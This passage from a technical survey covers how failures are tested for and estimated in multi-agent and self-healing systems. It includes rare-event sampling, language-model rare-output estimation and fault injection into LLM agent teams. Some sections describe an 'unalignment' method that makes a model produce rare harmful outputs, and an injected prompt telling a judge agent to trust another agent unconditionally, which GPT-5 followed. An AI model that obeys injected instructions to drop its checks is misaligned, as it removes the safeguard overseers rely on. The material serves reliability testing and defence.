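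If a test changes one agent's action and the team then fails, the failure shows that the team cannot recover when that agent does something it would not have chosen. Fault injection would show much the same thing. But the team might never fail this way when all its agents follow their own policies.

The later *DiCriTest* (2025) also uses both variety and danger to generate test scenarios for decision-making agents. *FairTest* also searches for variety, but looks for runs in which a team treats its members unfairly.

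### Agents that expect different futures

Gross and colleagues propose DisQ, a method that looks for failures of cooperation without disturbing the agents. It applies to agents that all receive the same reward, so their estimates of the total future reward from any given state should be roughly equal. If they aren't, the agents' plans may be incompatible.

Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*) be the highest Q-value that agent *i* gives to any of its actions, based on what it observes in state *s*. The total disagreement is

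*D*(*s*) = the sum of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*) − *Q*ⱼ(*s*)| over all pairs of agents.

If one agent's estimate is 100 and the other's is 20, *D* is 80. A third agent with an estimate of 90 would raise *D* to 80 + 10 + 70 = 160. The state has a "Q-value gap" if *D* exceeds a threshold λ. The researchers set λ from 25 ordinary runs so that about one starting state in ten has a gap.

DisQ calculates *D* for each proposed starting state and runs the test only if there is a gap. The calculation requires one pass through each agent's neural network and no simulation, so DisQ can reject a test with very little computation.

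Gross and colleagues tried this in four environments. In Simple Spread, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent tells another where to go. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights while a wizard heals. The agents either shared one network or each had their own. A run counted as a failure if its reward was among roughly the lowest 5% in random testing.

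The researchers added DisQ to random testing and to a genetic algorithm, which combines and slightly changes the starting positions that led to the lowest rewards. The table gives the percentage of executed runs that failed, with two agents in each environment:

| Environment | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | Separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
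| Speaker Listener | Shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Simple Spread | Separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread | Shared | 5.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Coin Collector | Separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Coin Collector | Shared | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

DisQ helped most in Speaker Listener and did not help in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the starting positions hardly affect the result. It can also mislead the search for failures. When three agents with a shared network played Simple Spread, adding DisQ to random testing lowered the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4%.

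DisQ can find more failures per test but fewer in total. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, the genetic algorithm with DisQ ran 4,444 tests out of a budget of 25,000 and found 1,008 failures. Without DisQ, it ran all 25,000 and found 2,691. DisQ is therefore most useful when each test takes a lot of time or computing power.

### Disagreement that comes later, or never

DisQ checks only the starting state, so it misses agents that begin in agreement and diverge later. To see how much this matters, Gross and colleagues recorded the disagreement throughout 5,000 random runs of each kind and looked at those that failed:

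| Environment | Networks | Gap at the start | Gap only later | No gap at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | Separate | 22% | 59% | 18% |
| Simple Spread | Shared | 16% | 10% | 74% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Separate | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Shared | 11% | 4% | 85% |

About 10% of all runs begin with a gap, so a figure near 10% in the first column means the gap carries no information.

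Measuring the disagreement throughout each run would catch many of the later gaps, but the tester would have to run the simulation. It would help only when the agents have separate networks. In Simple Spread with separate networks, a gap appeared at some point in 82% of the failed runs and 38% of the others. With a shared network, the figures were 26% and 25%.

Failures without any gap are the more serious problem for self-healing systems, because two agents can agree and both be wrong. For example, two repair agents that rely on the same outdated count expect the same good result from a restart, so *D* is close to zero just before they cause an outage. A common cause, such as shared training, makes such agreement more likely.

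DisQ also depends on well-trained agents. Early in training, the Q-values are poor estimates, and the genetic algorithm alone did better on agents with separate networks and fewer than 8,000 training steps. A low reward also doesn't prove that cooperation failed, since a single agent may have played badly. In Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 48% of the failed runs but also in 22% of the others.

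### Which signal suits a self-healing system?

The methods differ in what a tester must have and what each test costs:

| Method | Access needed | Cost of a test | Failures it finds | Tested on self-healing systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility-oriented testing | A model with invariants, and readings of the system's variables | A simulated run of 6 to 11 minutes | Broken invariants while the system deals with a fault | Yes |
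| Predictor from weaker agents | Records of failures during training | Almost nothing to rank a situation, then a full run | Failures in situations that were also hard for weaker agents | No |
| Human-labelled states | Labelled examples, and the agents' actions and observations | A full run | Crashes that follow dangerous behaviour | No |
| MASTest | Control over the agents' actions, and records of their runs | A full run and an analysis of it | Varied failures after a changed action | No |
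| DisQ | The agents' Q-values | One pass through each network, then a full run if there is a gap | Low rewards that depend on the starting state | No |

Even the single "yes" covers only part of self-healing. Most of the nine behaviours in that study avoid a crash or collision, and two handle a lost connection. None involves spare replicas, or several agents whose repairs can interfere with each other. The DisQ experiments also used failures that were common by design, at about one run in 20, so they don't show whether disagreement would guide a search to a one-in-a-million failure.

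For a system like the ambulance service, fragility still seems the best starting point, because the recovery loop already measures much of what an invariant needs. Besides the number of working replicas, a tester could use the age of the information an agent is acting on, or the number of repairs waiting to start. In the AWS outage, the number of plans the slow Enactor was behind would have risen steadily before any address disappeared.

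The tester can take these readings by sending each replica a realistic request and counting the correct answers. The system's health checks are not enough on their own, because they can miss a grey failure. A fragility score based on them would then stay at 0.20 even though the service had already lost one of its two spares.

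## How can the probability of a very rare failure be estimated?

A trained adversary can make a system fail within a few runs, but its success rate is a poor guide to how often the failure will happen in service. In the trucking study, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 95% of its runs, while 2,000 ordinary runs produced none.

Operators need to know how probable a failure is to decide whether to fix it. In the example of the two agents whose updates corrupt a shared record if they come within 50 milliseconds of each other, a tester who controls the timing can produce the corruption in minutes, regardless of how often it would do harm in operation. It would do harm about once in four years if every corruption is harmful, but only about once in 400 years if corruption is harmful only while one particular replica is down. An operator would probably fix the first fault at once, but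 might live with the second.

A method can also be good at finding failures without being able to measure their probability. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) steers a diffusion model towards scenarios that make a system fail. The model of the scenarios need not match the real system, because simulations of the system guide the search. But a probability calculated from an inaccurate model of the scenarios would be wrong.

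Plain Monte Carlo testing needs about 100/*p* runs to estimate a failure probability *p* with a 10% error. Importance sampling and importance splitting can do this with far fewer.

### Importance sampling

Suppose that run *x* of a simulation has probability *p*(*x*) in normal operation. The probability of failure, μ, is the sum of *p*(*x*) over all runs that fail. In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from other probabilities, *q*(*x*), under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

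μ = the sum of *q*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all failing runs.

This is the average, over runs drawn from *q*, of a number that equals *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The tester can therefore make *N* such runs and estimate μ as

(1/*N*) × the sum of *w*(*x*) over the runs that failed, where *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

The ratio *w* is the run's weight. A run that is 100 times as common in the test as in service has a weight of 1/100. As long as *q* gives every possible failing run some chance of occurring, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test.

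Most runs have many steps. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that the weight of such a run is a product of one ratio per step, and that only the steps the tester has changed affect it. If the tester makes gusts of wind more likely but leaves the aircraft alone, the aircraft's responses have the same probability in the top and bottom of each ratio and cancel out. So the tester needs to know how likely each gust is, but not how the aircraft's software works.

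In long runs, the product can grow so large that a few runs dominate the estimate. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps, for example, multiplies to a weight of about 14,000.

### Making the ambulance service fail one time in three

In the ambulance service, suppose a run starts when one of five healthy replicas crashes and ends when the service loses its majority or all five replicas are healthy again. The next event is another crash with probability 0.0385 when one replica is down and 0.0148 when two are down. Otherwise, it is a repair.

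For this small system we can calculate the answer exactly. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the chances of losing the majority before full recovery, starting with one and with two replicas down. Then

*h*₁ = 0.0385 × *h*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.0148 + 0.9852 × *h*₁,

which gives *h*₁ = 0.00059, or about one run in 1,700, as before.

Now suppose that a tester who doesn't know this answer sets both crash probabilities to 0.5. A third of the simulated runs then end in a loss. If the service goes straight from one crash to three, the weight is

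(0.0385/0.5) × (0.0148/0.5) = 0.00227.

(The calculation uses unrounded probabilities.) If one replica recovers on the way, the run includes an additional repair and an additional crash, which multiply the weight by 0.15. The different routes contribute as follows:

| Route | Share of simulated runs | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to three crashes | 25% | 0.00227 | 0.000568 |
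| One recovery on the way | 6.25% | 0.00034 | 0.000022 |
| Two recoveries on the way | 1.6% | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |
| Three or more recoveries | 0.5% | 0.00001 or less | Almost 0 |
| Full recovery, no loss | 66.7% | – | 0 |
| Total | 100% | – | 0.000591 |

The total is the true probability. Any single test will differ from it by chance, but about 270 runs are enough for a typical error of 10%, while plain Monte Carlo would need 170,000.

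### Learning better probabilities from the runs

Setting both probabilities to 0.5 was a guess. The ideal probability for each possible next event is its true probability times the chance of failure after that event, scaled so that the probabilities of all possible next events add up to 1.

With one replica down, a repair ends the run without a loss, so the ideal simulation always chooses a crash. With two down, a crash contributes 0.0148 × 1 to the probability of a loss and a repair contributes 0.9852 × 0.00059, or 0.0006, so the simulation chooses a crash 96.2% of the time. Every run then ends in a loss and has a weight of exactly 0.00059, so a single run gives the right answer. But we had to use that answer to work out these probabilities.

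The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal without knowing the answer. Corso and colleagues describe one round of it like this:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current probabilities and calculate their weights.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure.
3. Set a pass mark so that a chosen fraction of the runs, say a tenth, reaches it. The mark never goes beyond actual failure.
4. Change the probabilities so that runs like those above the mark become more likely, counting each run in proportion to its weight.

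Repeating these steps raises the pass mark until it reaches actual failure. In the ambulance service, starting at 0.5 makes losses so common that the pass mark is at actual failure from the beginning. Among the weighted losses, every event with one replica down is a crash, and so are 96.2% of the events with two down. One round with a large batch therefore gives almost exactly the ideal probabilities.

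Larger systems have too many states to list a separate probability for each one, so Corso and colleagues train a neural network to supply the probabilities. They tested this on a controller that balances a pendulum. Adaptive stress testing concentrated on one way for the pendulum to fall, while their method reproduced the range of failures. It also estimated the total probability of failure more accurately than plain Monte Carlo did, and used fewer runs.

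### Importance splitting

In importance splitting, the tester divides the path to failure into levels, saves the runs that reach the next level, and starts new runs from copies of them. This does not change the probabilities of events within a run.

In the ambulance service, the number of crashed replicas gives natural levels. Suppose the tester starts 10,000 runs with one replica down. About 385 of them reach two down before full recovery. The tester starts another 10,000 runs from copies of those 385, and about 154 reach three down. The estimate is

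0.0385 × 0.0154 = 0.00059.

The second factor is 0.0154 rather than 0.0148 because some runs drop from two crashed replicas to one, return to two and then reach three.

These 20,000 runs give a typical error of about 9%. Importance sampling took far less work here, but it required the tester to choose new probabilities. This method doesn't, though the simulator must be able to save a run partway through and continue it several times with different random events.

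The advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as the failure gets rarer. If a one-in-a-billion failure is divided into nine levels and each run has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the next level, about 8,100 runs per level give a 10% error. That is about 73,000 short runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need 100 billion full ones. The calculation assumes that all runs at a level have about the same chance of reaching the next, which depends on how well the levels reflect the real distance to failure.

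When it isn't obvious how close a state is to failure, software can search backwards from the failure states and count the fewest events needed to reach failure from each state. The tester then has to decide how many levels to use. If there are too few, hardly any runs reach the next level and the simulation ends before reaching failure, while too many levels waste time on copying runs. The tester can place each level by running a small batch first and choosing a point that a fixed share of the runs reaches, as Helal and Elvira do.

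### When failure depends on timers

Counting crashed components works poorly when the failure depends on exact times. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) gives the example of a system with mains power and a backup supply. The backup breaks after 9.8 to 12 units of time and takes at most 0.1 to repair. The mains breaks after 18 to 20. The system fails only if the mains breaks while the backup is down.

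In the shortest path to failure, the backup breaks twice, the second time just before the mains does. Both of the backup's working periods have to be close to 9.8, and the mains has to last nearly 20. Both supplies are working at the start of every run, so counting broken parts at that point doesn't show which runs are more likely to reach failure.

The 2025 version of the method, by Dengler and colleagues, includes the timers in the backward search. A simulator usually draws a part's lifetime when the part starts working. If it draws 9.9 for the backup and 19.9 for the mains, the system can fail in four events: the backup breaks, returns, breaks again, and then the mains breaks. With 9.9 and 18.4, failure takes at least 14 events. The method gives the first run a higher level and copies it more often.

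However, a run reaches a high level only if the simulator draws several unusual values at once. The 2026 version therefore redraws the remaining times as the run goes on, so the level depends only on what has already happened. If the mains has worked for 9.9 units, we know only that it will last at least that long, so any value from 18 to 20 is still possible. If the backup breaks at 9.9, the run is three events from failure, whatever value the simulator first drew for the mains. If the backup breaks at 11.5, the run is 13 events away.

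The 2026 version can also use the time elapsed since a run started. When estimating the probability that the system fails before a deadline, the simulator can stop any run that can no longer fail in time.

Dengler and colleagues tested 13 ways of setting levels on three models with failure probabilities between about 2 in 100 million and 5 in 10 million. Each simulation ran for 20 minutes. Redrawing the times helped most in the largest model. It made little difference in a model of two queues, where stopping hopeless runs did help. The estimates were still rough. In the largest model, a version that used the timers and the elapsed time but did not redraw the times typically had a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 47%.

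They also prove that if each timer can run out at any time from zero upwards, timers add nothing to a method that redraws, because any order of events remains possible. Crashes and repairs in the ambulance service have such timers, so the number of crashed replicas is enough there, though it would not be enough for two agents with fixed hourly timers.

### A precise estimate can be badly wrong

Testers calculate the margin of error from the failures they see in the test. If the test leaves out one way of failing, the remaining failures may still give consistent results, producing an estimate that has a small margin of error but is too low.

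Suppose 5% of crashes in the ambulance service come from a cause that takes down all five replicas together. A tester who has thought only of separate crashes makes those more likely in the simulation and leaves out the shared cause. The estimate will be one outage in about 41,000 hours, but the service actually stops about once in 1,900 hours. More runs will make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

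Including the shared cause isn't enough if the simulation makes it too rare. Suppose each run now has five healthy replicas and begins with the first crash. In reality, the shared cause is the first event in about 1 run in 96. The total chance of a loss is 0.0114 per run, and 0.0104 of that comes from runs that start with the shared cause. Say the simulation starts only 1 run in 10,000 with the shared cause, and ten teams each make 1,000 runs.

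About nine of the teams will never see the shared cause come first. They will estimate a probability of about 0.001, which is 11 times too low, with a small reported error. The tenth team will probably see it once. That run has a weight of about 104, so the team's estimate will be about 0.105, which is nine times too high. The method is unbiased because the average over many teams is correct, but an operator normally runs only one test.

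Adaptive methods can get into this situation by themselves. If the shared cause is missing from the first batch, the cross-entropy method may reduce the cause's probability to zero. Helal and Elvira describe a similar problem in an older method that moves its search towards the single best run found so far and can therefore settle on one kind of failure.

Splitting has a milder form of the problem. Its first runs use the true probabilities, so the shared cause appears as often as in reality. But levels based on separate crashes don't make it more frequent, so a very rare shared cause would probably be missed.

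### Mixtures and what they can guarantee

A common precaution is to draw some of the runs from the true probabilities. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a defensive mixture:

mixture = *a* × (probabilities that favour failure) + (1 − *a*) × (true probabilities).

A run can then be at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as likely in reality as in the mixture, so no weight exceeds that number. With *a* = 0.5, the largest possible weight is 2 instead of 104. The shared cause now comes first in at least 1 run in 192, so a team that makes 1,000 runs has about a 0.5% chance of missing it.

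Testers who suspect several kinds of failure can also use a separate set of probabilities for each and mix the sets. Corso and colleagues recommend dividing *p*(*x*) by the run's average probability across all the sets, rather than by its probability under the set that produced it. This takes more computation but provably gives less variable estimates. Helal and Elvira combine a mixture of this kind with levels and the cross-entropy method, so that different parts of the search can follow different failures.

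Because a defensive mixture limits the weights, Dietrich and colleagues can prove an upper limit on the probability of failure that holds for any finite number of runs. At 95% confidence, the limit is

average + √(7.4 *V*/*N*) + 8.6 *W*/(*N* − 1).

The average is the importance-sampling estimate, *V* is the variance of the individual results (the weight for a failed run and 0 for any other), and *W* is the largest possible weight. If the test produces many failures with small, similar weights, *V* is small and the last term matters most. That term shrinks tenfold when the number of runs grows tenfold, whereas in plain Monte Carlo the gap between the limit and the true value shrinks only about threefold. Dietrich and colleagues observed both rates in simulations of a car braking behind another car.

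The last term is large to begin with, though. Suppose we test the original ambulance service, without a shared cause, and draw half the runs from the true probabilities and half with both crash probabilities set to 0.5:

| Runs | Typical upper limit from the formula | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00235 | 0.00059 |
| 100,000 | 0.00078 | 0.00059 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00061 | 0.00059 |

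With 10,000 runs the limit is four times the true value, although the estimate has a typical error of only about 3%. A million runs of plain Monte Carlo would give a limit of about 0.00063, which is hardly worse.

For very rare failures, the guarantee saves no runs. To show that a probability is below one in a billion, the last term alone requires 17 billion runs, while the rule of three requires 3 billion without a failure. A sharper formula would help only a little, because a failure the tester hasn't thought of may appear only in the runs drawn from the true probabilities, where it is as rare as in ordinary testing. Importance sampling can save many runs only if knowledge of the system gives us reason to believe that it covers all the important ways of failing.

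### Learning only from the dangerous moments

The best-known use of these ideas in vehicle testing is dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2023. It deals with the curse of rarity, the problem that nearly all training data contains no information about crashes.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) explain how it works and extend it in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The automated car drives among simulated vehicles that behave like ordinary traffic most of the time. At critical moments, the simulation makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely by choosing each manoeuvre in proportion to its natural probability times the chance of a crash after it, the same rule as the ideal choice for the ambulance service. Weights then correct the measured crash rate. Because the simulation changes only a few moments, most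 of the ratios in the weight are 1, which avoids the problem of long products.

Dense reinforcement learning estimates the chance of a crash after each manoeuvre, which the rule requires. It starts the simulation in critical situations. It then removes the uncritical states from each recorded run and joins the remaining ones, so that information about a crash passes directly from one critical moment to the one before it. If a car follows another safely for ten minutes and then has to brake hard twice within five seconds, the program learns from those five seconds.

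The program uses surrogate models, which are simplified models of how an automated car drives, to decide which states are critical. Yang and colleagues warn that if the real car is unsafe in situations where the surrogate is safe, the test will rarely include the resulting crashes and may underestimate the crash rate.

Their extension therefore uses several surrogates with different weaknesses and adjusts the mixture as results from the real car come in. The program concentrates on the manoeuvres that the surrogates predict least accurately. In simulated overtaking, this was more efficient than either ordinary traffic or the earlier method with a single surrogate. The mixture covers more ways to crash, but the training still ignores any situation that all the surrogates handle safely, because it counts as uncritical.

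### Rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a list of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer a million times and a harmful one the next time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such rare outputs occur.

One method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often. The copy generates the test outputs, and each output's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Training rewards the copy more the closer it comes to the rare output, and penalizes it for departing from the original model. If the penalty is too weak, the copy learns only one or two ways of producing the output, so the estimate is far too low. If the penalty is too strong, the output remains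 too rare to measure.

To check their estimates, the researchers needed events whose true probability they could calculate. Most of the events they used were the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the output. At every step, the original model assigns a probability to every token, including those it doesn't choose. Adding up the rare token's probability at each step until it first appears, then averaging these sums over many outputs, gives its true chance of appearing, even if it appears in none of those outputs.

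The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For single tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, even with the training of the copy included. With 128 outputs from the trained copy of GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over the events rarer than one in ten million. That margin is wide, but narrow enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

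Both models are tiny by current standards, and a token appearing is a much simpler event than an agent deleting a database. Nobody could calculate the true probability of an event like that to check the estimate. Someone would also have to find a score that leads the copy towards every way of deleting the database. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command, because a score that is too narrow can miss failures altogether, which is worse than the estimate being somewhat less efficient.

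During training, they monitor the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is 100 if 100 outputs have equal weights, and close to 1 if one output dominates. A low value means that the estimate rests on very few outputs. A high value is less informative, because a way of failing that the copy has never produced adds nothing to either sum. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can stay high no matter how much of the true probability the estimate misses.

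## Do teams of language-model agents hide their failures in the same way?

In a team of language-model agents, several agents divide up a task, such as writing a program, and send each other plans, results and criticism in plain language. The team can mask faults with retries, reviewers and replacements, much as the ambulance service does. But most published teams often fail at their tasks even when nobody has injected a fault, so methods for estimating one-in-a-billion outputs are less useful for them than for systems that seldom fail in ordinary ways.

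### Failures are common, not rare

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, measured how often three well-known systems failed before injecting faults into them. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, did the same for a system of their own. (This is a different Lee from the one who tested aircraft software.)

| Task | System | Language model | Tasks failed without injected faults |
|---|---|---|---|
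| Writing code | MetaGPT | GPT-5 | 1% |
| Writing code | MetaGPT | DeepSeek-V3 | 11% |
| Answering questions about tables | Table-Critic | GPT-5 | 13% |
| Building web applications | MA-Mesh | GPT-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Shopping in a simulated online store | Camel | GPT-5 | 62% |
| Answering questions that require tools | MA-Mesh | GPT-4.1 mini | 67% |

The rates depend heavily on the task and the model, and newer models would probably fail less often. Still, a tester doesn't need rare-event methods to measure them. At a failure rate of 13%, about 670 ordinary runs give an estimate with a 10% relative error.

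Most of these failures, though, are wrong answers or unfinished tasks, and few would do severe harm. Critical failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, may still be rare. If 13% of runs fail and one run in 100,000 fails critically, a tester will see about 13,000 ordinary failures for every critical one.

### MeshHeal: review now, reroute later

When an agent fails, a team can try again, ask a critic to check the work, take a vote, give the agent's role to another agent or make a new plan. *MeshHeal* combines review with rerouting to deal with grey failures, in which an agent still answers but less well. It works like this:

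1. A neighbouring agent with the same ability scores each output from 0 to 1. It does this three times, and the median counts.
2. If the median is 0.40 or lower, if the three scores differ greatly, or if the agent is already under suspicion, two reviewers score the output. They exchange explanations and then score it again.
3. If their average is 0.40 or lower, the reviewers write their own versions, and a healthy agent combines these into a corrected output.
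4. The network compares the agent's recent scores with those of healthy neighbours doing the same kind of work. An agent that does persistently worse gets stricter reviews at first, and later stops receiving tasks.
5. After every ten tasks, an isolated agent can receive a trial task. If it scores well enough, it gradually returns to normal work.

The first three steps protect the current task, before there is enough evidence to judge the agent. The comparison in step 4 uses the score

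*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *d*,

where *x* is how far the agent has fallen short of its neighbours on average over its last eight outputs, *m* is the median shortfall among healthy neighbours, and *d* measures how much healthy agents vary, with a minimum of 0.10. An agent gets stricter reviews when *z* reaches 1.2, and loses its tasks when *z* is at least 2 twice in a row.

If *m* is 0 and *d* is 0.10, an agent that scores 0.15 below its neighbours has a *z* of 1.5, so it gets stricter reviews but keeps working. In the study, healthy agents scored 0.89 on average and degraded ones 0.08. With the same *m* and *d*, that gap of 0.81 gives a *z* of about 8.

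The researchers created the faults themselves so that they would know which agents were faulty. In two of six agents, they replaced a 120-billion-parameter model with a one-billion-parameter model. MeshHeal still answered 83.9% of the benchmark questions correctly, about as many as before the change. Symphony, which makes several plans in parallel and takes a vote, came second with 80.7% and used more than twice as much text as MeshHeal.

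In a separate test with mathematics problems, MeshHeal isolated the two agents after an average of 8 and 12 tasks. After the researchers restored the stronger model, the agents took about 45 tasks to return to normal work. A network that heals this cautiously can be short of agents for longer after a fault is gone than it took to detect the fault.

The corrections in step 3 did more good than harm. They fixed 15 of 32 sampled wrong answers and made only one of 32 sampled correct answers wrong.

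MeshHeal can isolate a few bad agents, but its slower detector can miss critical failures because it compares each agent with its neighbours and cannot recognise a cause common to the whole network. If a faulty update makes every agent worse at once, they all fall short by about the same amount, so *z* stays near zero. The reviewers would also be worse at their job.

### MA-Mesh: giving the role to a new agent

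In MA-Mesh, a language model first divides the task into roles and decides which agents should check which others, and by what criteria. Every message between an agent and the rest of the team then passes through that agent's proxy, a small supervising program.

If an agent doesn't answer in time, its proxy asks a separate "meta-agent" for a replacement with the same role. If the answer fails the checks, the proxy sends it back with criticism. After too many failed attempts, it replaces the agent.

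Lee and colleagues tested this by shutting down agents at random and by deleting, replacing or shuffling words in their prompts and outputs. They compared MA-Mesh with C+I, which adds two agents that challenge and inspect the others' work but cannot replace anyone. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed without injected faults and with all three kinds of fault at once:

| Task | MA-Mesh, no faults | MA-Mesh, all faults | C+I, no faults | C+I, all faults |
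|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building desktop applications | 75% | 66% | 68% | 2% |
| Building web applications | 60% | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Questions that require tools | 33% | 24% | 30% | 4% |
| Difficult science questions | 68% | 61% | 65% | 16% |

MA-Mesh needs both the checks and the replacements. In the web task with all faults, it completed 50% of tasks with both, 18% without the checks, and 4% without the replacements.

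The experiments assume that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail. Lee and colleagues leave such failures to the underlying infrastructure. This is a large assumption, because a proxy can fail as silently as a repair agent in the ambulance service. A proxy that accepted every answer would seem to work until its agent made a mistake.

### What voting buys

Redundancy helps much less when the components fail often. Suppose that three agents vote, that each fails independently with probability *p*, and that the vote fails when at least two of them do. The chance of that is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³:

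| Each agent fails | The vote fails | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35% of the time | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.6 times |
| 1% | 0.03% | 34 times |

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, measured the benefit for agents that read European Chemicals Agency web pages and list a substance's official hazard statements. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times, and the researchers excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors. The vote kept every statement that a majority of the agents reported. An answer was correct only if it matched the agency's list exactly, so agreement between the agents did not count as proof.

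| | Failed runs | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote masked 36 of the 37 individual failures, but it was not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. Designers should therefore compare a vote with the best single agent, because a team without redundancy would use that agent.

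The estimates are also less certain than their ranges suggest. The ranges account for different starting assumptions but not for sampling error, and the calculation treats ten readings of the same page as ten independent tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance only once, the range became 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 41% for a vote calculated from the three agents' results. Nine substances are too few to show whether the two differ.

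The program that combines the answers can fail as well. If it fails with probability *v* and the agents outvote the correct answer with probability *Φ*, the system fails with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*)*Φ*.

Adding agents can reduce *Φ* but not *v*. If *v* is 5%, the vote's calculated failure rate rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, hardly better than Gemini alone. The vote's only failure in the experiment also came from how it combined answers. A server error had removed Gemini's reply, so the two remaining agents had to agree, and one of them left out a statement.

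Common causes appear to matter little in the study's calculation. Even if all of GPT-5-mini's failures also affected the other two models, the upper limit for the vote would rise only from 6.2% to 7.2%. But this version of the common-cause model assumes that shared failures are no more frequent than the best agent's failures, which are rare here. It leaves out causes that affect only the two weaker models, even though two wrong votes are enough to outvote a correct one.

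Qwen failed in all ten readings of three substances and never on the other six. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, which was not among Qwen's three. If it had been, the vote would have failed at least seven times instead of once. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate a 4 in 7 chance that the two models would fail on different substances, so the good result was partly due to luck.

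### Telling recovery from luck

A team can finish its task after a fault because it repaired the damage or because the fault happened not to matter. Jia and colleagues designed their fault-injection tool to tell these apart. It can insert 15 types of fault:

| How the tool inserts the fault | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| It changes a prompt | Confused roles, blind trust in another agent, contradictory instructions, vague instructions |
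| It rewrites what an agent produces or remembers | Impossible plan, missing information, lost memory, overfilled memory, invented fact, wrong tool, wrong input to a tool, badly formatted input |
| It reroutes messages | Endless loops, floods of duplicates, messages to the wrong agents |

For each type, the researchers measured how often the team responded to the fault, how often the response fixed it, and how often the team then completed the task. For example, a team given 100 tasks, each with an injected fault, might respond to the fault in 60, fix it in 45 and complete 40 of those 60. If the team completes 70 tasks overall, it completed the other 30 without responding to the fault. The 70% success rate would therefore overstate how well the team recovers.

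The benchmarks determined whether a task had succeeded. Four researchers studied some of the logs and defined categories of response, and GPT-5 then sorted the remaining logs into them. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a separate sample. Each task ran only once per fault, so some successes and failures may reflect the models' normal variation.

Teams were good at handling faults with a recognisable form. Simple filters in MetaGPT removed duplicate and misdirected messages, and the system still completed more than 93% of the tasks it could do without faults. Errors in the meaning of a message were harder to handle. When the tool inserted invented facts, MetaGPT completed only 45% of those tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3.

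Table-Critic has a judge that checks another agent's reasoning and sends mistakes back for correction. The researchers introduced a fault into this safety function by telling the judge to trust the other agent unconditionally, then inserted mistakes into that agent's reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still completed 71% of the tasks it had previously solved, but with GPT-5 it completed only 6%. GPT-5 usually followed the faulty instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the reasoning anyway. A better model can therefore make a team more fragile if the team's safety depends on an agent disobeying a faulty prompt.

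Jia and colleagues conclude that teams with a checking loop cope better than those that pass work from one agent to the next in sequence. This is plausible, but each system in the study did a different kind of task, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

### A second path removes mostly the visible failures

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied the messages between agents. They note that earlier research, such as *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025), mostly looked at the agents' reasoning, system design and the checking of results. Their tool dropped, delayed or damaged messages in 15,882 runs, and 80% of these runs failed. They compared the message sent with the message received to check whether the fault had occurred, and used a separate program to judge the final result.

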